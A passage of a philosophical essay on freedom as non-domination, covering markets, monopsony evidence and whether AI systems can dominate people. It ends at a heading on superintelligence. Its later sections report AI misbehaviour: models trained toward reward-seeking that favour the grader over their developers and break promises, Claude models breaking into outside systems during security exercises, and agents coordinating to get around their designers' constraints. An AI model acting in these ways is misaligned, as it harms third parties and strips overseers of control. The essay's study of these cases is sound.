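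The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks this concedes too little. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he treats hunger and untreated illness as unfreedoms in their own right, because freedom consists partly in what people can actually do. He recalls that when he was a child, a Muslim labourer named Kader Mia came through the gate of the Sen family's house in Dhaka with knife wounds in his back, and later died in hospital. Mia's wife had begged him not to look for work in a Hindu area during riots between Hindus and Muslims, but the family had nothing to eat. Pettit could say that poverty exposed Mia to his killers, but Sen holds that Mia was already unfree when he left home that morning.

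They disagree more directly over an example in Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A disabled woman can't leave her house without help. Sen imagines her with no help, then with volunteers who take her wherever she likes, and then with paid servants who have to obey her. For a republican, the important difference is between the volunteers and the servants, since the volunteers could stop coming. Sen accepts that this matters, but he objects to a theory on which she is no freer with the volunteers than with no help. He concludes that no single idea captures every aspect of freedom.

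If Sen is right, droughts and diseases take away a good deal of freedom, and an AI system that cured diseases would restore some of it. A defender of AI rule would still have to weigh that gain against the freedom the system took away.

The political theorist Judith Shklar questioned whether as many misfortunes are natural as it seems. In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), she argued that the line between misfortune and injustice depends on what people could have done. An earthquake is a misfortune, but if buildings fell because contractors had bribed the inspectors, the survivors have also suffered an injustice. Shklar also blamed officials and citizens for "passive injustice" when they could have prevented a harm and did nothing. Rousseau had made a similar point about the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, when he reminded Voltaire that nature had not built twenty thousand houses of six or seven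 storeys there.

An injustice of this kind need not involve domination. A lazy inspector wrongs the people in an unsafe house, but he has power over them only if he can decide as he likes whether the house is safe. The political theorist Eric MacGilvray draws a more radical conclusion in *Liberal Freedom* (2022). He thinks the origin of a constraint matters little compared with whether it makes people less fit to be held responsible for what they do, and whether human beings could remove it. On a test like this, smallpox may have become a question of freedom once there was a vaccine. As technology improved, there would also be fewer forces that nobody could prevent. If an AI system could stop every flood, for example, any flood that still happened would result from a decision.

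Famine shows how hard it can be to separate nature from society. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the previous five-year average and 13 per cent above that of 1941, a year without famine. Yet as many as three million people died, which Sen attributed to wartime prices rising far beyond what rural labourers earned. Some historians think he underestimated the harvest failure, but a bad harvest alone would not explain why the labourers starved while people in Calcutta with steady wages and subsidised rice mostly did not.

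### The case that markets protect freedom

Hayek would have been reluctant to blame prices. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he asked what would happen to highly paid workers in war industries when demand for their skills fell after the war. If trade unions kept their wages up, some would stay unemployed until they accepted less. A government that refused to allow this unemployment would have to order people into other jobs or raise all other wages through inflation. Hayek thought it better to let the wages fall, which also spares officials from choosing who has to move.

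Hayek concluded from cases like this that the only alternative to submitting to the impersonal forces of the market is to submit to the "equally uncontrollable and therefore arbitrary power of other men". But if power is arbitrary because nobody can control it, then the market, being equally uncontrollable, should be arbitrary too. Hayek would presumably have answered that only a will can be arbitrary. He also exaggerated in allowing only two options, since most rich countries have combined markets with public control for about a century. He accepted some of this mixture himself, including a minimum income for everybody.

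In another passage in the same chapter, Hayek defends submitting to social forces that serve no single purpose. He says that a complex civilisation depends on people adjusting to changes whose causes they can't understand, and that refusing to submit to such forces is a kind of failed rationalism. He also thought that a society permanently subordinated to one goal could not be free, and he warned against trying to master social forces as engineers master natural ones. A supporter of the replacement argument might take the passage out of context as advice for living under AI, but an AI system that directed an economy would resemble Hayek's planner much more than his market.

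Pettit reached a milder version of the same view in "Freedom in the Market" (2006). He argued that if a pattern of property ownership is the unintended result of many people's adjustments to each other, it can be like a natural environment, affecting what people can do without subjecting them to anyone's will. Exchange need not involve domination either, because in a labour market that works well, people who suffer under one employer can go to another. Pettit wanted regulation to keep it that way. He was not enthusiastic about markets, and called his attitude to them complacency.

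Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, thinks that republicans should be enthusiastic about competitive markets. He builds on Adam Smith's observation that a tradesman with a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to all of them but not absolutely dependent on any. In a perfectly competitive market, a buyer or seller has no discretion to abuse. An employer who pays less than the going wage loses his workers, and one who bullies them must pay them extra or lose them too. Taylor compares this with the separation of powers in a constitution, except that perfect competition would eliminate economic power, not just divide it.

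Taylor knows that perfect competition doesn't exist. He wants the state to break up employers' cartels, give workers vouchers towards the cost of moving, and perhaps pay everyone an unconditional basic income so that they could leave the labour market. His later book, *Exit Left* (2017), extends the idea to marriage and housing, where people may also need money to leave. He is less supportive of trade unions, which he regards as another concentration of power, and he would let employers sack people without giving a reason. He argues that in a competitive market this is no more arbitrary than a customer going to a different shop.

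That comparison is the weakest part of Taylor's case. Losing one customer in a thousand barely affects a shop, but a worker who loses a job usually loses most of his income at once. Taylor's basic income would reduce the difference, and his argument seems to depend on it more than he admits. His theory would permit employers to sack workers at will only where workers could easily leave their jobs, and few countries have made that easy.

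Taylor also answers the worry that nobody agreed to be ruled by prices. When a school allocates places by lottery, nobody controls the draw, but parents can still accept the result if the public has endorsed the lottery and someone fair supervises it. Taylor thinks a democracy can adopt markets in the same way. He concedes that some readers will find it strange to call people free because none of them can affect prices. But his answer gives people control at a higher level, since they decide whether to have a lottery or a market. It also makes his defence of markets conditional on people being able to reverse that decision.

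### How much power employers have

Economists can estimate how far real labour markets are from Taylor's ideal. The method goes back to the idea of monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Taylor's example is the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, which for decades was close to being the only employer in Butte, Montana. Suppose that a mine has to pay all its workers the same wage, *w*. To attract one more worker it must offer slightly more, and must then give the same rise to everyone already there. How large the rise has to be depends on the elasticity of labour supply, *ε*, which is the percentage by which the mine's workforce grows when it pays 1 per cent more. The full cost of the extra worker is then

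*w* × (1 + 1/*ε*).

The mine makes the most profit if it stops hiring when this cost equals *m*, the revenue that the last worker brings in. Its best wage is therefore

*w* = *m* × *ε* / (1 + *ε*).

If workers are quick to come and go, *ε* is large and the wage is close to *m*. With an elasticity of 9 the mine pays 90 per cent of *m*, with 4 it pays 80 per cent, and with 1 it pays half.

The market for hospital nurses is a good place to look for this kind of power, because a town may have only two or three hospitals. In the early 1990s, a change in the law made the US Department of Veterans Affairs replace its national pay scale for nurses with one based on local wages. This gave economists a natural experiment, because pay rose by different amounts at different hospitals for reasons that had little to do with how many nurses each one wanted. *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (2010),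 by Douglas Staiger, Joanne Spetz and Ciaran Phibbs, found that a hospital that paid 10 per cent more got only about 1 per cent more nursing in the short run, an elasticity of about 0.1. Nearby hospitals also changed their wages in response, which they would have had no reason to do in a perfectly competitive market.

With an elasticity of 0.1, the formula implies that nurses earn about 9 per cent of the revenue they bring in, which is implausibly low. The formula assumes that an employer can keep paying the low wage for ever, but nurses who won't move house within a year may do so within five. The low elasticity is therefore good evidence that hospitals can set wages, but weak evidence of how far they push them down.

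Mergers give a more direct measure. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021), Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt compared pay in American areas where hospitals merged between 2000 and 2010 with pay in areas without mergers. Most mergers had no detectable effect. But where a merger greatly reduced the number of independent employers, the pay of nurses and pharmacy workers was 6.8 per cent lower after four years than it would otherwise have been. Pay was 4 per cent lower for skilled staff outside the health professions and unaffected for unskilled staff, perhaps because a hospital cook can also work in a hotel. The losses seem to have been smaller where unions were strong. These findings support Taylor's view that people are safer when they have somewhere else to go, and also the exception he makes for unions in towns with few employers.

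However, having many employers to choose from may not be enough. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks such as labelling pictures, workers can leave a job with a click and choose from thousands of others. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), by Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, again found elasticities of around 0.1 there, both in a large set of advertised tasks and in five experiments that had varied pay at random. One likely reason is that each task pays only a few cents, which makes it hard to justify the time spent finding a better one.

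None of these studies measures domination. Wage data give a rough idea of how many people are stuck, but don't show what an employer can do to them. Someone who posts a badly paid task on a website has some power over a stranger's earnings for ten minutes, but none over the rest of their life. A hospital manager has much more power over a nurse, since a nurse who stays after a pay cut would probably also stay after an unfair rota or a humiliating remark.

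### Domination without a master

Some followers of Karl Marx would say that the market would dominate workers even if every worker could leave every employer. The political theorist William Clare Roberts makes this case in *Marx's Inferno* (2017). According to Polychroniou in *Dismantling Domination*, Roberts argues that Marx cared about liberty more than equality and belongs in the republican tradition. On his reading, people in a market society depend for their living on what countless others decide to buy and sell. Those others answer to nobody for their decisions, and there is nobody to reason with about the prices that result. Roberts told Polychroniou that this impersonal domination changes the other kinds of domination people experience.

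Capitalists don't escape it either. A bakery owner who wants to pay her staff more may go out of business if the bakery across the road doesn't do the same. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* describes how Marx treated capitalists as personifications of capital, whose conduct is strongly shaped by competition. The historian of ideas Bruno Leipold, quoted in Spectre's *Marx's Republican Communism*, writes that Marx applied republican ideas about one individual's arbitrary power to a structure of property and to impersonal market forces.

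Pettit replies that it can't be objectionable in itself for people to be subject to something they haven't brought under their control. Languages change without anyone choosing it, and few people think somebody should stop them. The comparison is fair but limited, because a change in a word's meaning rarely makes anyone lose their home. Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* gives a better reason for thinking that language is harmless. Every speaker takes part in making and changing the rules, so a language doesn't usually give some people authority and deny it to others. A market is different because people with more money have more influence on its outcomes.

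A further difficulty for Roberts is that being subject to other people's free choices seems to be part of living among free people. A novelist whose books don't sell depends on the uncontrolled choices of strangers. Removing that dependence would mean giving the novelist, or someone else, control over what the strangers read, which would make them less free. To show that the market dominates, Roberts has to explain what makes it worse than this. The most promising answer is that people depend on the market for things they need to survive, such as food, and nobody needs readers to survive.

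The political theorist Alex Gourevitch gives that answer in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), a study of nineteenth-century American labour reformers, above all the Knights of Labor, a large workers' organisation. The reformers agreed that a wage labourer could leave any particular employer, but argued that people who owned neither land nor workshops had to work for some employer and obey whichever one they chose. Gourevitch calls this structural domination. Legislatures write property law and the police enforce it, so property is hard to compare to a natural environment, as Pettit had done. If an unemployed man starts growing vegetables on an empty estate, other people will force him off the land.

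In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis explains how this sort of domination can exist without a conspiracy. He describes it as a relation between dominators, the dominated, and regulators, which are the roles and norms that uphold the dominators' power. He argues that owners have collective power over workers even though they don't act jointly. In his summary of the article, he compares this to Jean Renoir's film *The Grand Illusion*, in which decent French prisoners and decent German gaolers are caught up in a war that none of them is to blame for.

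This conflicts with Lovett and Pettit's answer to the coalition problem, on which a group dominates someone only if its members are ready to act together. Employers who have never met are not such a group, but they can still leave a worker without an alternative, just as drivers can cause a traffic jam without planning to. Whether they dominate the worker depends on whether domination requires somebody who could decide to interfere, or only a situation that people maintain and in which some of them have to obey others. Pettit holds that it requires somebody who could decide to interfere. Structures such as sexist norms and unfair bargaining rules matter to him because they more or less guarantee that particular husbands and employers will dominate particular people.

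Gädeke takes a position between the two sides. She argues that the mugger in the park would dominate his victims in one society but not in another. An ordinary mugger succeeds because nobody happens to be near, and he loses his power as soon as someone turns up. Gädeke calls this opportunistic power and denies that it is domination, however frightening it may be. She then imagines a sexist society in which people tolerate the mugging of women, so the mugger can count on getting away with it whoever is watching. His power over women is robust, and he therefore dominates them, but he does not dominate men because the police would come if he robbed them.

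Both muggers have the same gun, but Gädeke argues that other people turn the second mugger's strength into domination. She calls these people peripheral agents. They would include neighbours who don't care and police officers who don't take a report. They don't themselves dominate the women, but a husband or a slaveholder could not keep his position without people like them.

A woman in that society might avoid men altogether. Pettit would say she risks being dominated but isn't dominated yet. Gädeke thinks she already is, because she still lives under norms that give her no say in how people see and treat her. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, but doesn't claim that the system has a power of its own. The system consists of what many people do every day, and it would end if enough of them stopped.

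Gädeke's account can be extended to the workplace. A bad-tempered foreman is mainly a nuisance where other jobs are plentiful. In a company town, he may be a master if the law lets the company evict the people he sacks and no shop will give them credit. On this view, supply and demand alone don't dominate anyone, but markets become part of domination when they combine with laws and customs that let some people give orders others can't refuse. This seems more plausible than claiming that markets always dominate or that they never do. It also explains why domination can be reduced without abolishing markets.

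### How far governments can change markets

Political scientists disagree about how much markets constrain governments. Charles Lindblom took the pessimistic view in "The Market as Prison" (1982). *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly 2007) explains his argument that many reforms automatically trigger their own punishment. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, employers might cut jobs and investors might move their money abroad, so no serious party proposes it. Nobody has to organise the punishment, or even intend it. A government can make a company pay tax but can't make it expand, so it has to keep giving the company reasons to expand. Lindblom observed that democracies had arisen only alongside markets, but he thought that no market society could be fully democratic.

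In September 2022, Liz Truss's government in Britain announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and investors sold British government bonds. The interest rate on thirty-year bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days, which endangered pension funds. The government cancelled most of the cuts in October and Truss resigned. The bond traders had no power to remove a prime minister, and most of them were only trying to avoid losses. Yet the episode also shows that public institutions can influence markets, because the panic subsided only after the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds.

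The punishment is also less automatic than Lindblom feared. Germany introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour in 2015, when about 15 per cent of employees earned less than that. *Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wage* (Dustmann and colleagues, 2022) compared more and less affected workers and regions, and found that wages rose and employment did not fall, while some low-paid workers moved to larger and more productive firms. Monopsony, an employer's power over wages, helps to explain why. An employer with this power hires too few people because raising pay for a new worker means raising it for everyone. A legal minimum removes that deterrent because the employer already has to pay everyone the higher wage. Doubling the minimum overnight might still do the damage Lindblom described.

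Competition law can restore workers' ability to leave for another job when employers have restricted it. In the 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and other technology companies agreed not to recruit each other's staff. The engineers could still resign, but they were less likely to get offers that would have raised their pay. The US Department of Justice made six companies end these agreements in 2010, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a claim by about 64,000 employees. To the engineers, their pay must have looked like the result of supply and demand, although a few executives had been quietly holding it down.

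Central banks intervene on a larger scale. To curb inflation, which reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022, the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March of that year to over 5 per cent by the middle of 2023. This made mortgages more expensive for millions of people who had never heard of the committee that set the rate. In Britain, the Bank of England sets the interest rate, but the elected government sets the inflation target. Voters have only a remote influence on either, though they have no influence at all on natural events such as earthquakes.

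Lindblom stressed that markets depend on government. A review of his *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books attributes to him the rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. In a later book, quoted in First Things' *State and Market*, he called today's economy a "governed market system" in which the state is the largest buyer. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he also considered it naive to believe that the market entirely steers companies, since their managers make many far-reaching decisions that neither competition nor customers force on them.

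Nobody controls most market prices on most days, but people do control the rules under which they buy and sell, and the powers those rules give to employers and banks. They control these badly and unequally, yet they have banned child labour, capped working hours and broken up monopolies, often despite predictions of ruin.

### The dilemma for the replacement argument

Anyone who wants to justify rule by AI by comparing it with markets has to decide whether markets dominate people. Suppose they don't, for the reasons Hayek, Pettit and Taylor give: no single will sets prices, people can leave one buyer or seller for another, and a democracy can change the rules. Now suppose an AI system sets every wage in a country. Workers certainly can't take their labour to a competitor, whether or not the system has a will. The system may also have more discretion than any company. Taylor points out that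 a monopsonist would like to pay each worker the least he or she would accept, but that hardly any can, because they don't know what that amount is. An AI system with access to everyone's bank records and job applications might be able to work out that amount.

A defender could avoid this by proposing many competing AI systems, with a right to switch between them and a legislature that could regulate them all. Taylor's reasons might then apply, but that would be because people had kept both the market and the legislature. Under a handover, they would keep neither in any useful sense.

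If instead Roberts or Gourevitch is right that markets dominate people, then people are not free under the forces that already govern them, and the second premise of the replacement argument is false. Nor would domination by markets justify domination by AI, just as a tenant whose landlord bullies him has no less reason to object when his employer starts bullying him too.

The defender may answer that AI would replace the market, so people would exchange one master for another and be no worse off. This is a better reply, since a slave sold to an owner with exactly the same powers is no less free than before. But he wasn't free before, and the sale gives him no reason to stop wanting to be. It is also doubtful that AI would have the same powers as the market. German workers who were badly paid in 2014 could vote for parties that promised a minimum wage, and they got one. If an AI system that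 no election could affect had set their pay, they could only have hoped for it to change its decision.

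## Whether an AI system can dominate, or only the people behind it

Hoping that a system will change its decision makes sense only if the system makes decisions. Farmers also hope for rain, but nobody decides whether it rains. The third premise of the replacement argument, that rule by AI would be no different for freedom, therefore depends on what kind of thing the AI system is. If it is as mindless as the weather, either it dominates nobody or some people use it to dominate others. But if it is enough like a master, it may dominate people itself, even if no human wants it to.

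### What a dominator has to be

Most republicans hold that only an agent can dominate, so they say the weather dominates nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent, in this sense, as something with a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires.

A system can be very simple and still count as an agent. List and Pettit begin *Group Agency* (2011) with a small robot on a table top that finds fallen cylinders and sets them upright. They count it as an agent, though a very simple one. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for agency: states that represent how things are, states that encode goals, and the ability to act on the world in pursuit of those goals. A man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three. A volcano meets none of them, and treating it as if it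 had goals doesn't help anyone predict eruptions. A firm does meet them, since economists can hardly explain what it does without treating it as pursuing profit.

Consciousness is not among the conditions. Republicans could hardly add it, because the state is one of the dominators that worry them most, and few people think a state feels anything. Groups can also decide things that none of their members would, which weakens the reply that a state borrows its consciousness from the people who make its decisions. Suppose a panel of three may evict a tenant only if she owes rent, has had a proper warning and has somewhere else to live. Each member thinks exactly one of these requirements is unmet, but each picks a different one. If they vote on the requirements one at a time, each passes by two votes to one, and the panel evicts the tenant although no member believes it should. List and Pettit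 use cases like this to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right.

Whether an AI system can be morally responsible is a harder question. For List, moral agency requires the ability to reason about right and wrong as well as intentional agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who are dominated typically have cause for resentment. But it makes little sense to resent something that can't understand the complaint, so an AI system without moral understanding might be dangerous without dominating anyone. On the other hand, a king who has lost his mind may not be responsible for the executions he orders, but that doesn't make his subjects any freer, and they can resent the courtiers who keep him on the throne.

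Domination probably takes more than intentional agency, though. A dominator seems to need both a goal-directed capacity to interfere and the ability to make its interference depend on what people choose. A man-eating tiger near a village meets List's conditions, because it can tell where the villagers fetch water, wants to eat them, and changes its habits when they hunt it. The tiger endangers the villagers, but it would be odd to say that it rules them, because it can't set terms by sparing a family that pays tribute or punishing one that complains. A slaveholder can make his treatment of people depend on whether they obey. An AI system can do this too if it can send a message telling someone to accept a flat by Friday or go to the bottom of the list.

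Something with all these capacities may still only be carrying out another agent's decisions. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that one party very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. A computer that applies preset rules is a tool of whoever set the rules. But Lazar thinks a system may itself be exercising power if it has learned its own rules and works at a speed and scale that its operators can't control. He stresses that this does not make it conscious or a moral agent.

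### Three ways to run a housing list

Suppose a city owns 5,000 flats and lets an AI system decide who gets them. Rosa, who has two children and no secure home, is on the waiting list.

In the simplest arrangement, the director of housing decides how many points applicants get for a disability or a year of waiting, and the system adds them up. If the director dislikes Rosa because she once organised a rent strike, he can change the points or put a mark on her file. He has the same power over her as if he kept the list himself, unless somebody can check him. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly argues that if the values companies build into AI coerce users, the primary coercer is the person or organisation that defined those values, and the coercion is real even though it is indirect.

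If the city bought the housing system from a company, that company may dominate Rosa as well. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that the developers of AI systems used in areas such as healthcare can dominate the people who depend on those systems. The company could change Rosa's place on the list with a software update. She is not its customer and might never find out.

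AI used as an instrument can also strengthen a master who already exists. A director who wanted to punish Rosa once needed clerks to go along, and one of them might have refused or told a newspaper. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, points out that the leaders of large platforms can change how their systems treat billions of people without anyone else's willing compliance. His example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to make Facebook's news feed show less politically divisive material. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) poses a related dilemma about much more capable AI. If such a system did not share human aims, it might dominate humanity, but if it did what its owners wished, they would have more power than anyone can be trusted with.

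Now suppose the council gives the system only two goals, to keep people off the streets and to keep the rents coming in. The system works out its own criteria from past tenancies, interviews applicants by telephone and revises its methods every night. It ranks Rosa 4,112th, a result neither the council nor the company could have predicted. By Lazar's test, the system exercises power over her. List compares the designers of such a system to parents, who do a great deal to shape their children but don't normally answer for what those children do as adults.

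The council still has power over Rosa, however. Lazar says that existing systems are always also tools for some people's power over others, even when they exercise power themselves. The bailiff who ran a Roman estate was usually a slave, so the slaves in the fields lived under both the bailiff and his owner. The council is in the owner's position for as long as it can overrule the system. It need not do so often, since republicans count a power even when it is unused. But officials must be able to tell which decisions to overrule. If they can't, they can only accept every allocation or switch the system off, which would leave nobody able to allocate 5,000 flats.

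It can also be hard to find anyone to blame when such a system does harm. List thinks the people who operated, authorised or designed an AI system may be responsible for what it does, but that their combined shares may not account for all of the responsibility. He compares this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List suggests treating sufficiently advanced AI systems as responsible in their own right, as some philosophers want to treat companies. That might formally account for the missing responsibility, but Rosa would gain little from the right to blame a system that has no money and can't feel shame.

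Warehouses already use systems that fall somewhere between an instrument and an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "algo-bosses" that assign work and then cut the hours of workers who miss the system's own efficiency standards, or even fire them. The workers typically have no way to contest this. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its software tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in just over a year. The company said supervisors could override the system.

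The encyclopedia lists algo-bosses as a possible case of mastery without a master. That seems premature for Amazon, whose managers chose to use the software and could have changed it. A worker's day may be the same whether a manager or the software set the target, but the remedy differs. Workers can bargain with managers who control the targets, but if the managers can't control the targets either, bargaining will achieve little until somebody regains control of the system.

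Rosa's troubles might also come from several systems, none of which has much power over her by itself. A private landlord's software rejects her because of her poor credit score. A bank's system lowered that score because she moves often, and she moves often because no landlord will give her a lease. The city's system then counts the rejections as a sign that she would be an unreliable tenant. None of the people behind these systems meant to keep her homeless. If this is domination, it is the structural kind that Gourevitch found in the position of workers without property.

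Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that the law is badly prepared for such cases because liability depends on identifying one actor, one action and one harm. He adds that the European Union's AI Act focuses on individual models, much as regulators before the financial crisis examined individual banks and neglected the system they formed. In his main example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills found ways to communicate through shared infrastructure. They sent tens of thousands of messages, built on each other's discoveries and got around some of the constraints their designers had set.

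That episode also weakens Lovett and Pettit's answer to the coalition problem. The jogger in the park is safe from her neighbours because they would find it difficult and risky to discover each other's intentions. AI systems can exchange messages in moments, and copies of one model may not even need to, since they are likely to respond to a situation similarly. A crowd of separate systems could therefore become a team much faster than a crowd of people.

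Landlords can also coordinate through simpler software. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords had given it confidential data that the software used to help them keep rents high. RealPage denied breaking the law. If the allegation was right, tenants faced something closer to a joint decision than to the impersonal price they thought they were paying.

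### Comparing AI with a drought, a price and an official

The replacement argument lumps together forces that have little in common except that most people can't control them. The table compares some of them with a governing AI, meaning a system with the kind of authority a city or national government has.

| | Drought | Market price | Bureaucracy | Corporation | Governing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
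| Does it represent individuals? | No | No | Yes, in its files | Yes, as staff and customers | Yes, perhaps in great detail |
| Does it aim at outcomes? | No | No, though traders do | Yes | Yes, mainly profit | Yes |
| Can it single people out? | No | Rarely | Yes, within its rules | Yes | Yes, at little cost |
| Does it adapt to resistance? | No | Yes, without a plan | Slowly | Yes | Yes, perhaps in seconds |
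| Does it respond to reasons? | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | To some extent |
| Can someone change it? | No | Partly, through laws and central banks | Yes, legislators and ministers | Yes, owners and regulators | Yes today, but perhaps not after a handover |

People have no reason to try to please a drought, and those who prayed for rain believed that someone was sending it. But they do have reason to please something that keeps a record of each person and can treat one differently from another. Rosa has reason to sound grateful in her telephone interview, and to stay away from the next rent strike if her attendance might end up in the system's records. Pettit's eyeball test is meant to detect this kind of deference. Influence can also go unnoticed. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already threaten republican liberty, because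 they can shape what people think and do while people have little power over the algorithms.

Aims and adaptation matter together. Suppose a village has three roads to market, and each floods half the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1/2)³, or seven in eight. But an opponent who can see which road the villagers are taking can stop them every time, even if he can block only one road at a time. Adaptation without an aim is less threatening. Bacteria can kill people by becoming resistant to antibiotics, but they are not trying to make anyone obey.

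The ability to respond to reasons counts partly in AI's favour. Nobody can argue with a drought, whereas Rosa could tell the housing system that it has confused her with someone else. Pettit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks free people have "a voice worth hearing and an ear worth addressing". But a system that can understand a complaint can also dismiss it, so the ability that makes it possible for people to hold the system to account also makes it possible for the system to be their master.

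Who is free depends on who can change the system, not just on whether someone can. If only the director can change the housing list, he is Rosa's master. If she and her fellow citizens share control of it, perhaps nobody is. If no one can change it, the system's power is unchecked. The same lack of a check is not a problem with a drought, because a drought doesn't make decisions.

A governing AI therefore has much more in common with a bureaucracy or a company than with a drought or a price. It may also combine powers that used to be separate. Lazar distinguishes between two kinds of power. Laws and languages have structural power, which shapes everyone's options, but no individual can quickly rewrite them. A go-between such as Iago in *Othello* adapts his methods to each victim but can deceive only a few people at a time. Search engines and social networks affect billions of people and can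 still treat each of them differently.

Lazar finds something encouraging in this. Markets and languages are hard to reform because they result from countless uncoordinated choices, but algorithms have operators, so people know whom to hold responsible and what to change. Lazar is not a republican. He thinks eliminating every possibility of interference would be impossible and undesirable, and would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. His suspicion of algorithmic power rests on that risk, on equality and on people's ability to govern themselves together, so it does not depend on Pettit's theory being right.

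### Evidence from 2026 about what AI systems pursue

Two pieces of research published in 2026 make it harder to believe that saying an AI system aims at something is only a figure of speech, like saying that water wants to run downhill.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's work, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because the grader normally rewards what the developers want. The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed.

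Researchers took two versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, one from late in the run and one from earlier. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. With the earlier version, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other copy. With the later version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

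The team also tested trivial preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, models increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leaders. Training made little difference when neither party to the conflict was the grader. This suggests that the models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to anything they had read. The tests covered only coding tasks, and the invented documents may have influenced the models in unintended ways.

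This is close to a direct test of List's conditions. The researchers changed what a model represented as true, and its actions changed as one would expect if it had a goal. The result also complicates the idea that AI is just its owner's instrument, since the late version often acted against what it took OpenAI's leaders to want. Developers can influence such a model through the grader, but only to the extent that the grader measures what they care about. If the city's housing system had learned to pursue high scores from a grader that rewarded filling flats quickly, it might favour applicants who could move in tomorrow over families with greater needs.

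The other evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had instructions stating that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had at first explained three of the incidents by saying that the models believed their targets were part of the simulation. It later decided that this explanation relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of their beliefs.

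When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic described the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness in pursuit of a task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

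Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did or had pursued goals beyond the task. So the incidents give little reason to think that AI systems want to rule, though they are good evidence that such systems can pursue a goal for many hours in ways their makers did not foresee. The models did not dominate the organisations they broke into. Their power was closer to what Gädeke calls opportunistic, because it depended on a mistake that Anthropic could correct. A system with legal authority over housing would have power that did not depend on a mistake.

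### AI as a social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that it is "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. They add writing and print to Farrell and Shalizi's earlier comparison of large models with markets and bureaucracies, because all of these let people use information that others have accumulated. Farrell and Shalizi restated the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they reject the idea that large models are self-motivated agents in the making.

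If they are right, the replacement argument may seem stronger. The comparison also has a good deal of truth in it. When Rosa asks a chatbot what the housing law says, she is using something like a library, and the information comes from lawyers and officials she will never meet. Talk of AI as an agent can also distract from the company that owns it.

But the social technologies that Farrell and his colleagues list affect freedom in very different ways. Bureaucracies, unlike writing, give people orders, and people have long complained about being at the mercy of officials. Calling AI a social technology therefore leaves open whether it can dominate. It may not even rule out AI being an agent, since List argues that well-organised groups such as companies and states are agents themselves, and he describes them as artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

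Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "self-motivated". Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, which fits Farrell and Shalizi's view that models have no ambitions of their own. But a dominator does not need ambitions of its own. The Roman bailiff may have cared only about meeting his owner's quota, and the slaves in the fields were still in his power. What people connect a model to matters more than whether it has ambitions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that AI systems already pilot vehicles, make financial trades and help run potentially dangerous industrial processes. A model that summarises the housing rules for Rosa is much like a reference book, but the same model becomes more like an official once the council lets it decide where she will live.

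### How a superintelligence would differ

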